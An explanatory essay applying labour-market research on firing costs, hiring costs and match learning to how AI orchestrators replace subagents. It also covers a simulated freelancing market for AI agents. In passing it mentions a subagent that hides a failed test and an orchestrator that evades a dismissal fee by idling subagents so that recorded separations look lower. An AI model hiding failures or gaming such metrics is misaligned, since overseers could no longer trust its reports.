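Hopenhayn and Rogerson's tax goes to the government, which returns the money to all households equally, whereas severance pay goes to the dismissed worker. Who receives the money can make a large difference. In *Job Security Provisions and Employment*, Lazear (1990) argued that compulsory severance pay need not affect employment in a perfectly functioning market, because employers and workers can adjust wages to cancel it out.

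Suppose a job lasts up to two years, and the worker could earn 100 a year elsewhere. A new law requires the employer to pay 50 if it dismisses the worker after the first year. If wages stay at 100, the employer will keep anyone who brings in more than 50 in the second year, because keeping them loses less than dismissing them.

The two sides can instead agree on pay of 52.4 in the first year and 150 in the second. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, this is worth the same as 100 in both years. In the second year, keeping the worker costs the employer 150 and dismissing them costs 50, so the employer keeps the worker only if they bring in more than the difference of 100, as it would have done without the law. A dismissed worker receives 50 in severance pay and earns 100 elsewhere, so they get 150 either way. The employer owes the extra 50 whether the worker stays or goes, so it doesn't affect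 the decision.

Suppose the 50 goes to lawyers and officials instead. A dismissed worker receives none of it, so has no reason to accept lower pay at the start. The employer and worker together lose 50 if they separate, however they divide the wages, so they do best to stay together unless the worker would bring in less than 50. They can avoid the cost only by avoiding the event that triggers it. For example, if the law applies only to dismissals, the employer can pay the worker to resign.

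Real laws often combine severance pay with restrictions on how and when an employer may dismiss someone. *Pareto Improving Firing Costs* (Karabay and McLaren, 2011) counts both as firing costs. Lazear's argument applies only to the part the worker receives.

Even for that part, the argument depends on several conditions. Starting pay must be free to fall, so a minimum wage of 80 would rule out the agreement in the example. The worker must also be willing to wait for the money. A worker who discounts the future at 20 per cent values the extra 50 next year at only 41.7 today, which is less than the 47.6 cut in starting pay that the employer needs. The agreement may also fail if the worker cannot borrow or fears that the employer will break its promise of higher pay later. Lazear himself read European data as showing that severance pay reduces employment, which suggests that some of these conditions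 do not hold in practice.

In *Labor Market Fluidity and Aggregate Productivity*, Kudoh and Miyamoto (2026) model a firm that must pay unproductive employees the same wage as everyone else. Some employees become unproductive in their present job, and the firm can dismiss each of them only with a certain probability per period. If this probability is 0.25 and nobody leaves for other reasons, unproductive employees stay for an average of four periods. In the model, making dismissal easier raises output per worker and, in a version fitted to the Japanese economy, raises wages too, with only a modest effect on unemployment. They note that the limit on dismissal would have no effect if the firm could set each person's wage separately, because it could cut the pay of unproductive employees until they chose to leave.

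Wages may also adjust only partly when firing costs rise. In Piccirilli's model, a union sets wages and dislikes seeing its members dismissed. It accepts lower wages in bad times to save jobs and asks for higher wages in good times to limit hiring that would end in dismissals. When the law makes firing more expensive, firms have more reason to avoid it themselves, so the union can focus more on wages. Employment becomes steadier, but less than it would if wages did not adjust.

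### When a charge affects an orchestrator

An employer that pays 50 to a court has 50 less to spend on other things, but an entry in an orchestrator's accounts may have no consequences. Suppose a program deducts 10 credits for each replacement, and nothing else depends on the balance. An orchestrator that always chooses the agent most likely to succeed will replace its subagents as often as before. The charge can change the orchestrator's decisions only if a designer includes it in the orchestrator's objective or limits how many credits the orchestrator can spend.

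The designer can include the replacement charge in the orchestrator's objective by subtracting it from the score used in training, or by instructing the orchestrator to weigh it against the expected benefit. An instruction is easier to add, but a language model may give the charge more or less weight than the designer intended, and the designer can find out how much only by testing.

A budget limit works differently, because the effect of the charge depends on how much money is left over. Suppose an orchestrator has 100 credits and 20 tasks that cost 4 credits each, which leaves 20 spare credits that are worth nothing if unused. At 10 credits per replacement, it can replace two subagents and still finish every task, but not three, so the charge acts as a quota of two replacements. If the orchestrator had only 80 credits, even one replacement would use up the money for two and a half tasks,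 which are worth $4 at an 80 per cent success rate and $2 per success. The same charge therefore costs nothing in the first case and $4 in the second, although a replacement does equal good in both.

Lazear's argument also applies differently to software. A subagent that shares an owner with its orchestrator does not normally negotiate its pay, so no change in price will offset a charge paid into its account. In an open market, where agents have different owners, they could offset the charge by changing the price. If a rule required a delegator to pay 4 for cancelling a task, the two sides could lower the advance payment by 4 and raise the completion payment by the same amount. Cancelling would then cost no more, relative to finishing, than it did before the rule.

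### Real costs and artificial ones

Some replacement costs exist whether or not the accounts record them, such as the tokens a new subagent uses to reread files. An artificial charge uses up nothing because it only moves credits from one account to another, and the owner can set it at any level.

This distinction determines whether inaction is good. If dismissing a worker uses up 50 in resources, the firm in the example is right to tolerate a gap of 21.4 between good and bad times, because closing the gap would cost more than it gained. If the 50 is only a transfer to the government, society loses the output that closing the gap would have added and saves no resources. Similarly, an orchestrator that already counts its real costs correctly will keep some subagents too long if it faces an additional charge for replacing them.

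An artificial charge can help if the orchestrator overlooks part of the real cost. Suppose the subagent succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks, the successor at 85 per cent, and the real replacement cost is $1.50. If the orchestrator counts only the $0.60 it pays to brief the successor and ignores $0.90 of later work to rediscover what the first subagent knew, it will replace the subagent whenever more than 6 tasks remain. With 10 tasks left, replacement gains $1.00 and costs $1.50, so it is churn. An artificial charge of $0.90 raises the threshold to the correct level of 15 tasks.

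If the orchestrator had already counted the full $1.50, the same charge would raise the threshold from 15 to 24 tasks. With 20 tasks left, it would keep the weaker subagent and miss a net gain of $0.50, because a successor would have gained $2.00 and cost $1.50. The right charge is therefore the real cost minus the part the orchestrator already counts, plus any cost its decision imposes on others. A designer could estimate the part the orchestrator overlooks by recording how many tokens new subagents spend repeating earlier work.

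A fixed charge is less suitable when the orchestrator misjudges the benefit of replacement. Suppose it knows the real cost but overestimates every successor's success rate by 5 percentage points. It expects a successor with a true rate of 85 per cent to succeed 90 per cent of the time, so it calculates a gain of $0.20 per task instead of $0.10. For this successor, an extra charge of $1.50 brings the threshold back to the correct 15 tasks.

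But the same charge is too high for a better successor. If the successor's true success rate is 90 per cent, replacement is worthwhile when more than 7.5 tasks remain. The orchestrator expects a rate of 95 per cent, and therefore a gain of $0.30 per task, but the charge makes it wait until more than 10 tasks remain. With nine tasks left, it would reject a replacement that gains $1.80 and actually costs $1.50. Correcting the estimated success rates would fix both decisions, which no single charge can do.

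## What firing costs have done in human labour markets

In economists' models, firing costs reduce both hiring and firing, but total employment can rise or fall. To test this in real labour markets, researchers have to separate the effect of firing costs from other differences between places with strict and lenient firing rules.

### Similar unemployment, different flows

*What Hides Behind an Unemployment Rate* (Blanchard and Portugal, 1998) compared Portugal, where the law strongly protects jobs, with the United States. Over the previous 15 years, both countries had an average unemployment rate of about 6.5 per cent. But unemployment lasted more than three times as long in Portugal, and the share of the labour force that became unemployed was less than a third as large.

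These differences cancel out because the unemployment rate is roughly the share of the labour force that becomes unemployed each month multiplied by the number of months people stay unemployed. If 2 per cent of the labour force loses work each month and takes 3.25 months to find more, the rate is 6.5 per cent. If a third as many people lose work but they take three times as long to find more, the rate is still 6.5 per cent.

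About half of the difference in flows arose because Portuguese firms created and destroyed fewer jobs. The rest arose because fewer workers moved in and out of jobs for a given amount of job creation and destruction. This second kind of movement is closer to what happens when an orchestrator replaces a subagent and the work stays the same.

Portugal and the United States differ in many other ways, so Blanchard and Portugal call job protection only a plausible explanation. They also found that stricter protection goes with smaller flows and longer unemployment across a wider set of countries. This is still only a correlation, but it shows why a total can mislead when it doesn't measure turnover. For example, two orchestrators may each have ten subagents running at any moment while one replaces its subagents three times as often.

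### Dismissal rules in American states

American states allow a better comparison, because their courts changed the rules on dismissal at different times. The traditional rule was that an employer could dismiss a worker for any reason or none. During the 1970s and 1980s, most state courts adopted one or more of three exceptions:

- The public-policy exception stops employers from dismissing someone for, say, serving on a jury or reporting the employer's wrongdoing.
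- The good-faith exception mainly covers employers who fire a worker to avoid paying a promised benefit. In one leading case, a company dismissed a salesperson just before a large commission was due.
- The implied-contract exception applies when an employer has implicitly promised not to dismiss people without good cause, for example in a staff handbook. Such a promise can cover an entire workforce, so this exception reaches much further than the other two.

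*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) measured the effect of each exception using a monthly survey of about 100,000 adults from 1978 to 1999. For each state that adopted an exception, it compared employment in the two years before adoption with employment in the second and third years after. It then subtracted the change over the same months in states that had adopted none.

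In their main estimates, the implied-contract exception lowered the share of people in work by about 1.6 per cent, or 16 jobs in every thousand. Their other estimates ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. The public-policy and good-faith exceptions had no robust effect on employment, and none of the three had a clear effect on wages. These results give little support to Lazear's argument that lower pay could cancel out a firing cost, though that argument doesn't cover lawyers' fees, which make up much of the cost of a lawsuit.

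The loss of jobs also faded. Six to seven years after a state adopted the implied-contract exception, the estimated loss was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. Employers may have overreacted at first because legal and personnel journals exaggerated the threat. They may also have learned to avoid the cost by having new employees sign a statement that the employer could dismiss them at any time. Or the fading may be a statistical artefact, because by then few states without the exception remained for comparison.

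At first, the losses were largest among women and less-educated workers, who change jobs often. Later they were larger among older and more-educated workers, who are more likely to sue. Employers seem to have responded first to how often they would have to dismiss someone and later to how much each dismissal might cost.

*Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) studies the same court decisions using data on individual workplaces. After states adopted the exceptions, fewer workers moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms opened. Factories used more capital per worker but produced less from a given amount of labour and capital. Models of a whole economy predict this loss when firing costs keep workers where they produce less. But employment also grew strongly after the exceptions, which the theory doesn't explain, and Autor, Kerr and Kugler consider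 their results tentative.

### Small and large firms in Italy

A 1990 reform in Italy let economists compare small and large firms within one country. From 1970, an Italian firm with more than 15 employees had to take back anyone it dismissed unfairly and pay the wages they had missed. Smaller firms were exempt until the reform, which made them pay between 2.5 and 6 months' wages for an unfair dismissal. The rules for larger firms did not change.

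In *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows*, Kugler and Pica (2005) followed permanent workers in social security records from 1986 to 1995. They included only firms with fewer than 35 employees, so that firms above and below the 15-employee line would be similar, and left out firms that had crossed that line before the reform.

Among men, the share who left their employer in a given year fell from 32 to 26 per cent in small firms and from 24 to 21 per cent in larger ones. The fall was 3 percentage points greater in small firms, where dismissal had become more expensive. After adjustment for age, occupation, industry and region, the difference is 2.9 points, or about 9 per cent of the earlier rate in small firms. For women, the reduction was 3.4 points, or about 10 per cent. Hiring also fell, by 8 per cent for men and 9 per cent for women.

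The reform had a modest effect on tenure. If men's separation rate in small firms would have fallen only to 29 per cent without the reform, their expected tenure rose from about 3.4 to 3.8 years because of it, assuming a constant rate.

The effect should be larger where employers need to change their workforce more often, and it mostly was. Women's separations fell by 20 per cent in industries where the volatility of employment before the reform was two standard deviations above the average, and by 48 per cent where it was three standard deviations above. Hiring of both men and women followed the same pattern, but men's separations did not.

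Separations had begun to fall faster in small firms in 1989, a year before the law. Kugler and Pica suggest that employers anticipated it, but there may have been another cause. In 1991, the government cut payroll taxes for firms with more than 15 employees, which could have raised hiring there and made hiring in small firms look worse by comparison. However, the tax cut does not readily explain the fall in separations, and a recession in 1992 and 1993 should have increased them.

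Kugler and Pica (2008) found a negligible effect on net employment, which is consistent with a firing cost that reduces hiring and firing by similar amounts. Fewer small firms entered the market after the reform. In the 2005 version of the paper, Kugler and Pica also found that more small firms closed, perhaps because a firm that shut down owed nothing for unfair dismissals, but in the published version they found no effect on closures.

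In 2012, Italy did roughly the opposite and reduced job protection, with different effects on firms above and below 15 employees. *How Reducing Employment Protection Affects Job Creation and Job Destruction* compares the two groups using records from 2005 to 2014. The reform may have led firms to cut more jobs but not to create more. One possible reason is that employers did not trust the new rules to last. Someone hired today may still be employed when a later government makes dismissal expensive again, so a temporary cut in firing costs encourages hiring less than a permanent one.

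### What dismissal law protects

Firing costs can also encourage people to take risks at work. Suppose an engineer can spend a year on a new product that has a 50 per cent chance of success. The employer promises a bonus of 40 if it succeeds, and the extra effort costs the engineer 10. The expected bonus is 20, so the project is worth trying for the engineer.

Now suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the employer will dismiss a successful engineer to avoid paying the bonus. The expected bonus drops to 8, so the engineer is better off sticking to routine work, and the employer loses the new product. Economists call it hold-up when one side makes an investment and the other then uses its stronger position to take the return. A law against such dismissals makes the employer's promise of a bonus believable.

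Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (2014), tested this idea using the same differences in when American states adopted the laws. They found that the laws led to more innovation and more new firms, and that the laws against acting in bad faith mattered most. Autor, Kerr and Kugler found fewer new firms, so the effect on new businesses is unsettled.

*Labor Laws and Innovation* (2013), by the same three economists, found a similar pattern across countries. Stricter dismissal laws were associated with more innovation, while other labour laws had no such benefit. The data cover five countries from 1970 to 2002, according to a summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation, and the effect was stronger in industries that depend more on innovation.

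These results support some kinds of firing cost more than others. The good-faith exception seems to have increased innovation the most, and Autor and colleagues found that it had no robust effect on employment. The implied-contract exception is the one that reduced employment. A narrow ban on firing people to avoid paying them may therefore have benefits that a general charge on dismissal would not.

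Human dismissal law also has aims that have little to do with output. It is meant to protect workers from losing income that they and their families often depend on, and from the indignity of arbitrary dismissal. The public-policy exception also protects third parties, because a witness who fears dismissal may lie in court.

Economists can treat job security as a benefit, like sick pay, that costs employers money and that workers value. If workers value it at what it costs, wages fall by that amount and employment stays the same. Employers may offer too little of it on their own, because a firm that promises secure jobs may attract the people most likely to need the protection. A law requiring job security can then leave workers better off even if it raises employers' costs.

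A fee meant to keep a team of subagents stable serves none of these purposes. It does not replace anyone's lost income, and a flat fee would protect a subagent that hides a failed test as much as one that reports it.

### Two-tier labour markets

Many European governments tried to make labour markets more flexible without reducing protection for workers who already had permanent jobs. Blanchard and Landier explain that these workers expected to lose more than they gained from a general reform, and that their opposition made governments reluctant to attempt one. Governments instead let firms hire more people on temporary contracts, which an employer can end at little or no cost when they expire. If the employer keeps the worker after that, the contract becomes permanent and the usual firing costs apply.

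This gives the employer a reason to let a good worker go. Suppose a temporary worker has spent a year learning a job and now produces 104 a year. A newcomer would produce 100 for the same wage, and hiring one costs 2. Keeping the current worker is therefore worth 6 more over the next year than replacing them.

But keeping this worker means offering a permanent contract. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the employer will no longer need the job, and that dismissing a permanent worker costs 50. The expected firing cost is 10 a year, more than the 6 the employer gains by keeping the worker. So the employer replaces the worker with a new temporary one, and does the same again a year later.

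If the 50 is severance pay, these replacements are churn, because each one costs 2 and brings in a less productive worker. The employer would offer the permanent contract if dismissal cost less than 30. Raising the cost of firing permanent workers can therefore shorten temporary workers' stays.

Cheap temporary contracts also make employers more willing to give someone a first chance, which should reduce unemployment. Whether unemployment falls overall depends on how many of those people employers keep. If one temporary job in five leads to a permanent one, a worker will go through five temporary jobs on average, with four periods of unemployment between them. If each period lasts three months, the worker will spend an average of a year without work. If one temporary job in two led to a permanent one, the average would be two temporary jobs and three months without work.

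In *The Perverse Effects of Partial Labour Market Reform*, Blanchard and Landier (2002) studied young workers in France from the early 1980s, as temporary contracts spread. Their turnover rose substantially, but their periods of unemployment did not become much shorter. Blanchard and Landier conclude that the reforms, if anything, left young workers worse off. Other causes are hard to rule out, though, because much else changed in France over those two decades.

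Stronger evidence comes from a later reform in Italy, which in 2001 made it easier to hire temporary workers but kept strict protection for permanent ones. The change reached workers at different times, depending on which collective agreement between unions and employers covered them. *The Effects of Partial Employment Protection Reforms* (Daruich, Di Addario and Saggio, 2023) uses this timing to compare firms, drawing on records that link workers to their employers and to the firms' accounts. The share of temporary contracts rose, but employment did not. Firms gained most because their labour costs fell, while young workers lost earnings.

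American employers got round the implied-contract exception in a similar way, by using workers from temporary-help agencies. A firm can send these workers back when it no longer needs them, without dismissing anyone itself. *Outsourcing at Will* (Autor, 2003) found that states that adopted the exception had more temporary-help work, and that the exceptions explain about a fifth of the industry's growth between 1973 and 1995. In Autor's model, employers outsource the jobs that need little knowledge of the firm, because an outsider can do those almost as well.

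Firing costs reduce separations in the jobs they cover and can raise turnover in jobs they don't cover. A study that follows only the covered jobs will miss the second effect. For instance, Kugler and Pica followed permanent workers, so their main results cannot show whether small Italian firms turned to temporary workers after 1990.

### A prediction for teams of agents

If a fee applied to dismissing persistent subagents but not one-off ones, an orchestrator that can use both could likewise avoid the fee by choosing one-off subagents. The fee would therefore probably shift work towards one-off subagents, beginning with tasks that need little context.

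Suppose a service in the codebase migration needs n tasks, and a new subagent spends c reading the service's files. One-off subagents read them n times, at a cost of nc. A persistent subagent reads them once, but the orchestrator pays a fee f to dismiss it when the service is finished. If the two kinds otherwise do equally good work, one-off subagents are cheaper when

f > (n − 1)c.

With four tasks and a large service whose files cost $0.30 to read, the orchestrator switches to one-off subagents only if the fee exceeds $0.90. For a small service whose files cost $0.05 to read, the threshold is $0.15. A fee of $0.50 would therefore leave the large service with its persistent subagent and move the small one to one-off subagents, adding $0.15 in repeated reading. A fee of $1 would move both, adding $0.90 in repeated reading for the large service.

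In both cases, the orchestrator would dismiss fewer persistent subagents but create more new subagents in total. A designer who recorded only dismissals of persistent subagents would conclude that the fee had made the team more stable. The orchestrator could also avoid the fee by leaving persistent subagents idle instead of formally dismissing them, which would lower the recorded separation rate further.

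HASHIRU may already have an uneven charge of this kind. Its starting bonus applies to employees that run on the user's own computer, so it could lead the CEO to favour models on other companies' servers, depending on what those cost.

The with-and-without comparison that HASHIRU's evaluation lacks could also test this prediction, provided the orchestrator can choose freely between the two kinds of subagent and the experimenter counts both. If the share of work going to one-off subagents did not rise, or rose just as much for tasks that need a lot of context, the analogy with human labour markets would be a poor guide.

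A designer could close the gap by charging for every new subagent, including one-off ones. But the charge would also apply to jobs such as code review, which suit one-off subagents.

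## Searching for a worker and learning whether the match is good

The rule for replacing a subagent compares its success rate with a successor's, which assumes the orchestrator knows both. Employers seldom know how well a current worker or a replacement will perform. They spend money evaluating candidates before hiring, and they learn more about the person they hire by watching them work.

### When to stop looking

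Suppose an employer looks at candidates one at a time. Each look costs c and shows the candidate's quality x, meaning what the candidate would be worth to the employer over the whole job. The employer can then hire this candidate or pay c again to see another. The best policy is to set a reservation quality x* and hire the first candidate who exceeds it. A candidate of exactly x* is worth as much as continuing to look, so

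c = E[max(x − x*, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average gain from one more look. Candidates below x* count as zero because the employer would turn them down.

If quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a candidate exceeds x* with probability 1 − x*, and by (1 − x*)/2 on average. The cost c therefore equals (1 − x*)²/2, which gives

x* = 1 − √(2c).

At a cost of 0.02 per candidate, the reservation quality is 0.8. One candidate in five is good enough, so the employer sees five on average and spends 0.10. The person it hires is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8 after the cost of the search. A lower search cost makes the employer choosier and leaves it better off. At a cost of 0.005, the reservation quality is 0.9, and the employer sees ten candidates on average but spends only 0.05.

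An employer should also be more selective when it expects a worker to do more jobs. If the worker will do four similar jobs instead of one, a cost of 0.02 per candidate is only 0.005 per job, so the employer should hold out for 0.9 instead of 0.8. Likewise, an orchestrator that plans to keep a subagent should search harder than one that will use it once.

A charge on hiring, such as HASHIRU's starting bonus, affects this search only if the orchestrator has to start an agent and give it work in order to judge it. If the orchestrator can assess candidates before starting any of them, it pays the bonus only for the one it hires. The bonus is the same for every candidate, so the reservation quality does not change. If the orchestrator has to try candidates out, it pays the bonus for each one. A bonus of 0.06 then raises the cost per candidate from 0.02 to 0.08, and the reservation quality falls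 from 0.8 to 0.6. The team becomes more stable because the orchestrator accepts weaker agents.

Employers seem to lower their standards when candidates are harder to find. *Beggars cannot be choosers* uses records linking workers to their employers and finds that firms accept weaker applicants in tight labour markets, where there are many vacancies for each job seeker. It finds no evidence that firms offer higher starting wages instead.

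### What it costs to fill a job

Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed the standard economic model of search, in which employers also have to wait. An employer pays k for each month that a job is vacant. Vacancies fill at a rate of q per month, so a vacancy lasts 1/q months on average and costs k/q to fill. Employers open new jobs while this cost is below the value of a filled job. Each new vacancy makes the others slower to fill, and employers stop opening jobs when

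k/q = (p − w)/(r + s),

where p is the worker's monthly output, w the wage, r the monthly interest rate and s the separation rate. The right-hand side is the value of a filled job, which brings in p − w each month until the match ends.

Suppose a worker produces 100 a month more than they are paid, the interest rate is 1 per cent a month and the separation rate is 4 per cent a month. The filled job is worth 100/(0.01 + 0.04) = 2,000. If a vacancy costs 500 a month, employers open jobs until each takes four months to fill. If the separation rate falls to 1.5 per cent a month and wages stay the same, a filled job is worth 4,000, and employers are willing to wait eight months.

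*Imperfect Competition in the Labour Market* (Manning, 2010) treats the cost of hiring a replacement as a measure of what an employer loses when a worker leaves. An employer that could instantly find an equally good worker at the same wage would lose nothing.

Surveys of employers put this cost at several weeks' pay. Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, report that hiring a skilled worker in Switzerland costs about 16 weeks of wages on average. Searching accounts for only 21 per cent of that. Formal training and the new worker's low productivity at first account for 53 per cent, and the remaining 26 per cent comes from the disruption when colleagues stop to show the newcomer what to do.

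Muehlemann and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, found a lower total but a similar pattern among 1,001 German firms. The average hire cost about €4,700, or just over eight weeks of pay. About a third of this went on advertising, interviews and outside recruiters, and the rest on getting the new worker up to speed.

Each extra hire also costs more than the last. A German firm that hires 10 per cent more people spends about 13 per cent more on hiring. Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012) estimate in *The costs of hiring skilled workers* that a hire costs Swiss firms 10 to 17 weeks of wages on average, depending on firm size, but that one additional hire costs up to 24 weeks of wages. These rising costs give a firm a reason to spread its hiring over time.

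Even when each hire is expensive, hiring can be a small share of the wage bill if few workers leave. In Germany, for this reason, the share is only 1.9 per cent. Muehlemann and Pfeifer compare this with figures from other research of 1.5 per cent in California, where each hire costs less, and 4.5 per cent in the United Kingdom.

German firms where employees have a works council or other representatives spend about a third more on each hire. One explanation is that a works council can object to an appointment, which may slow hiring. Another is that workers leave such firms less often, so the firms benefit longer from training them.

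Since searching is the smaller part of the cost, making it cheaper may change little. Manning uses this argument to explain why the internet did not transform the labour market. Between 2005 and 2009, the share of unemployed British job seekers who looked for work online rose from 48 to 79 per cent, but an earlier study found that people who searched online did not find jobs faster. When applying is easy, people who know they have little chance of getting the job also apply, and the employer has to sort through them.

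This pattern may be stronger among software agents. An orchestrator can start a new subagent at once, so it does not have to wait to fill a vacancy. It still has to bring the subagent up to date and find out whether it is any good.

### Learning on the job whether a match is good

An interview reveals only part of what an employer wants to know. Jovanovic (1979), in *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover*, modelled how the employer and the worker learn the rest on the job. In the model, a worker is more productive in some jobs than in others, and nobody knows in advance which. Each period's output is the true quality of the match plus random noise, so both sides become more certain of the quality as results accumulate. If it looks too low, they part and the worker tries another job.

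It can be worth trying a match that looks slightly worse than the alternative. Suppose a worker can take a familiar job that produces 105 a month, or try a new one that is equally likely to produce 60 or 140, for an average of 100. Suppose also that the worker learns after one month which it is, and can then return to the familiar job at no cost. Over a year, the familiar job produces 1,260. The new one produces 100 on average in the first month and then either 140 or 105 a month, for an average total of 1,447.5.

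A match known for certain to produce 100 would not be worth starting, so the standard a match must meet rises with tenure as less remains to discover. Separations are rare at the beginning, when a few poor results could still be bad luck. They become more common as evidence builds up, then decline because most poor matches have ended.

The last part of this pattern can arise even if no job becomes safer. Suppose that out of 100 new jobs, 40 are poor matches, each with a 30 per cent chance of ending in any month, and 60 are good matches, each with a 2 per cent chance. About 13 per cent of all the jobs end in the first month. After six months, about 5 poor matches and 53 good ones are left, and the monthly separation rate has fallen to about 4 per cent. The rate falls because most of the poor matches have ended, although each remaining job is as likely to end as before.

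Real jobs follow a similar course. *The Analysis of Inter-Firm Worker Mobility* (Farber, 1992) examined more than 14,000 full-time jobs held by young Americans. The chance that a job would end in a given month rose until the third month and then declined. Most earlier studies found only a decline because they used annual data, which hide the initial rise.

In *Mobility and stability*, Farber reviews the wider evidence and reports that long employment relationships are common even though most new jobs end early. Robert Hall found in 1982 that a new job was unlikely to last long, but that a job which had already lasted five years had a substantial chance of lasting twenty.

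The decline could also occur because some workers change jobs often wherever they work. In the example of 100 jobs, the figures would be the same if 40 of the workers were like this. Farber found strong signs of such differences, since people who had moved often before taking a job were also more likely to leave it. Moves in the most recent year predicted leaving better than earlier moves did, so workers may settle down as they mature.

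The rise in the separation rate during the first three months is harder to explain by a fixed mix of frequent movers and stayers, which would produce a rate that only falls. People who are learning about a match need time before they give up on it, which could explain the rise. Farber considers the peak consistent with match quality that nobody can observe beforehand. A probation period could produce a similar peak, so the timing alone doesn't show that learning is the cause.

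Jovanovic's model also predicts that, among workers on the same wage, those with longer tenure are more likely to leave, because their matches have less chance of turning out better than expected. Research on young American men suggests that those with longer tenure are less likely to leave, perhaps because workers also gain useful knowledge as they stay.

### How much one bad result reveals

Jovanovic's reasoning gives an exact answer to how much an employer should learn from a result. Let σm be the standard deviation of true quality across agents, and σe the standard deviation of a single result around an agent's true quality. After n tasks, the best estimate of an agent's quality is a weighted average of its own results and the average for all agents. The weight on its own results is

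nσm²/(nσm² + σe²).

Suppose the average agent succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks. Each result is either a success or a failure, so a single result has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. If σm is 0.05 and true success rates follow a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of agents have true success rates between 75 and 85 per cent.

After one task, the weight on the agent's own result is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.16), or about 1.5 per cent. The weight rises to 13.5 per cent after ten tasks and reaches one-half after 64. A failure on the first task should therefore lower the estimate from 80 to 78.8 per cent, and even an agent that failed five of its first ten tasks probably succeeds about 76 per cent of the time.

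These small changes rarely justify a replacement. With the earlier figures of $2 per success and $1.50 per replacement, an orchestrator that has seen one failure should replace the subagent with an average one only if more than about 61 tasks remain. After five failures in ten tasks, the threshold is about 19 tasks.

An orchestrator that dismissed every subagent at its first failure would do much worse. Suppose half the available agents succeed 85 per cent of the time and the other half 75 per cent, which again gives a σm of 0.05. The better agents last longer under this rule and do more of the work, so the average success rate rises from 80 to 81.25 per cent. That gain is worth $0.025 per task. But the orchestrator replaces a subagent after 18.75 per cent of tasks, which costs about $0.28 per task. It spends eleven times as much on replacements as it gains from better matches, so this turnover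 is churn in the strict sense.

### Identical copies and different models

Two subagents that run the same model with the same instructions, tools and starting context have almost no difference in quality. In the formula, σm is zero, so the weight on an agent's own results stays at zero however many tasks it completes. One copy may fail where another succeeds, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, but a copy that has failed is no more likely to fail the next task than a fresh one. Under the rule of dismissal at the first failure, an orchestrator would therefore pay $0.30 per task for no improvement.

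This holds for copies at the moment they start. As a subagent works, its context window comes to differ from those of the other copies. If it misread a file early on, the mistake may spoil everything it does afterwards, and replacing it with a new copy may help. The new copy would be no more able than the old one was at the start, but it would not have the mistake in its context.

A failure can still be informative about the model that all the copies share, and the orchestrator can pool results across copies in a way that an employer never could with people. If 100 copies each complete one task, the orchestrator has one result for each copy but 100 for the model. If the standard deviation between models (σm) is 0.05, the orchestrator should give the combined record a weight of 61 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a record of one task. It therefore makes sense to keep one record for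 each combination of model and instructions, rather than one for each running copy.

Agents differ by model, as AOrchestra's results with Gemini and DeepSeek subagents showed, and by the instructions given to the same model. A new release can also make an old record out of date. The reasoning about search and matching applies to choosing between models or instructions much as it does to choosing between people.

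These choices are expensive to get right. Suppose one model succeeds on 85 per cent of tasks and another on 80 per cent, and an orchestrator tests each on a separate set of tasks to find out which is better. For the 5-point difference to be twice its standard error, each model has to attempt about 460 tasks. At $0.10 per attempt, the 920 attempts cost $92. If the better model earns an extra $0.10 per task, the orchestrator has to use it on 920 tasks to recover that cost. Testing both models on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, because some tasks are hard for both.

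Starting either model may cost only a few cents, so a charge on each new subagent leaves out the expensive part of hiring, which is assessing the models. However, one assessment serves every later copy of the same model, while a German employer has to train each new worker separately. A company that runs thousands of similar tasks can easily afford to compare the models, but a single small project usually can't.

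### A simulated job market for AI agents

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built AI-Work, a simulated market resembling a freelancing website, to study how AI agents compete when clients cannot see their skill. Each agent has a hidden skill and a public reputation for each type of task. In every round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains, and each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between its skill and the maximum. The platform ranks bids by reputation and price, then assigns the jobs. An agent's performance affects its reputation, which in turn affects its chances of later work.

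If we ignore the discount on older results, the reputation rule gives an agent's own record a weight of n/(n + W) after n jobs, where W is the strength of the starting assumption. The formula for learning from results gives the correct weight, which is n/(n + 64) in the example with σm = 0.05.

In their test of the whole market, Chiu and colleagues set W to 1, so a newcomer's first result counts for half of its reputation. They also discount old results by 15 per cent with each new one, so the latest result always counts for at least 13 per cent of the total. Reputations that change this quickly can be reasonable in AI-Work, where skills range widely and improve with training. Among copies of one model, the same rule would mostly reward luck.

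In one experiment, eight language models, all released in 2025, competed for jobs over 100 rounds against two simple programs with fixed strategies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B won the most work, with 15 per cent of the market, largely because its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick won the least, with 3.7 per cent. One of the fixed programs had almost the highest reputation but won only 5.2 per cent, so the amount of work an agent wins is a poor guide to how well it does that work.

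Instructions alone also made a large difference among agents that all ran GPT-5. Chiu and colleagues gave some agents a prompt that told them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead. These agents won 14.3 per cent of the market on average, compared with 9.7 and 9.3 per cent for agents given one of two standard prompts. The agents with the planning prompt had a slightly lower reputation than agents told simply to reason step by step, so the prompt helped them win jobs, but there was no sign that it improved their work.

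The rules of the market also matter. When the platform published the winning prices, agents undercut one another, and the average winning bid late in the simulation fell from 71 to 61 per cent of the budget. Paying agents for the quality of their results instead of a flat fee roughly doubled the benefit to clients, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. In the main experiments, quality-based pay also led agents to train more, though this effect varied when Chiu and colleagues changed other features of the market.

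#### When one agent can take every job

A busy human freelancer has to turn work away, which gives less established freelancers a chance. An AI agent can run a copy of itself for each job, so it need not turn any away. Chiu and colleagues found that when agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share.

The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 if all agents receive equal amounts and close to 1 if one agent receives nearly everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job and fell to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation, because agents could specialise. The 100 agents in these runs acted at random, so concentration does not require clever strategy.

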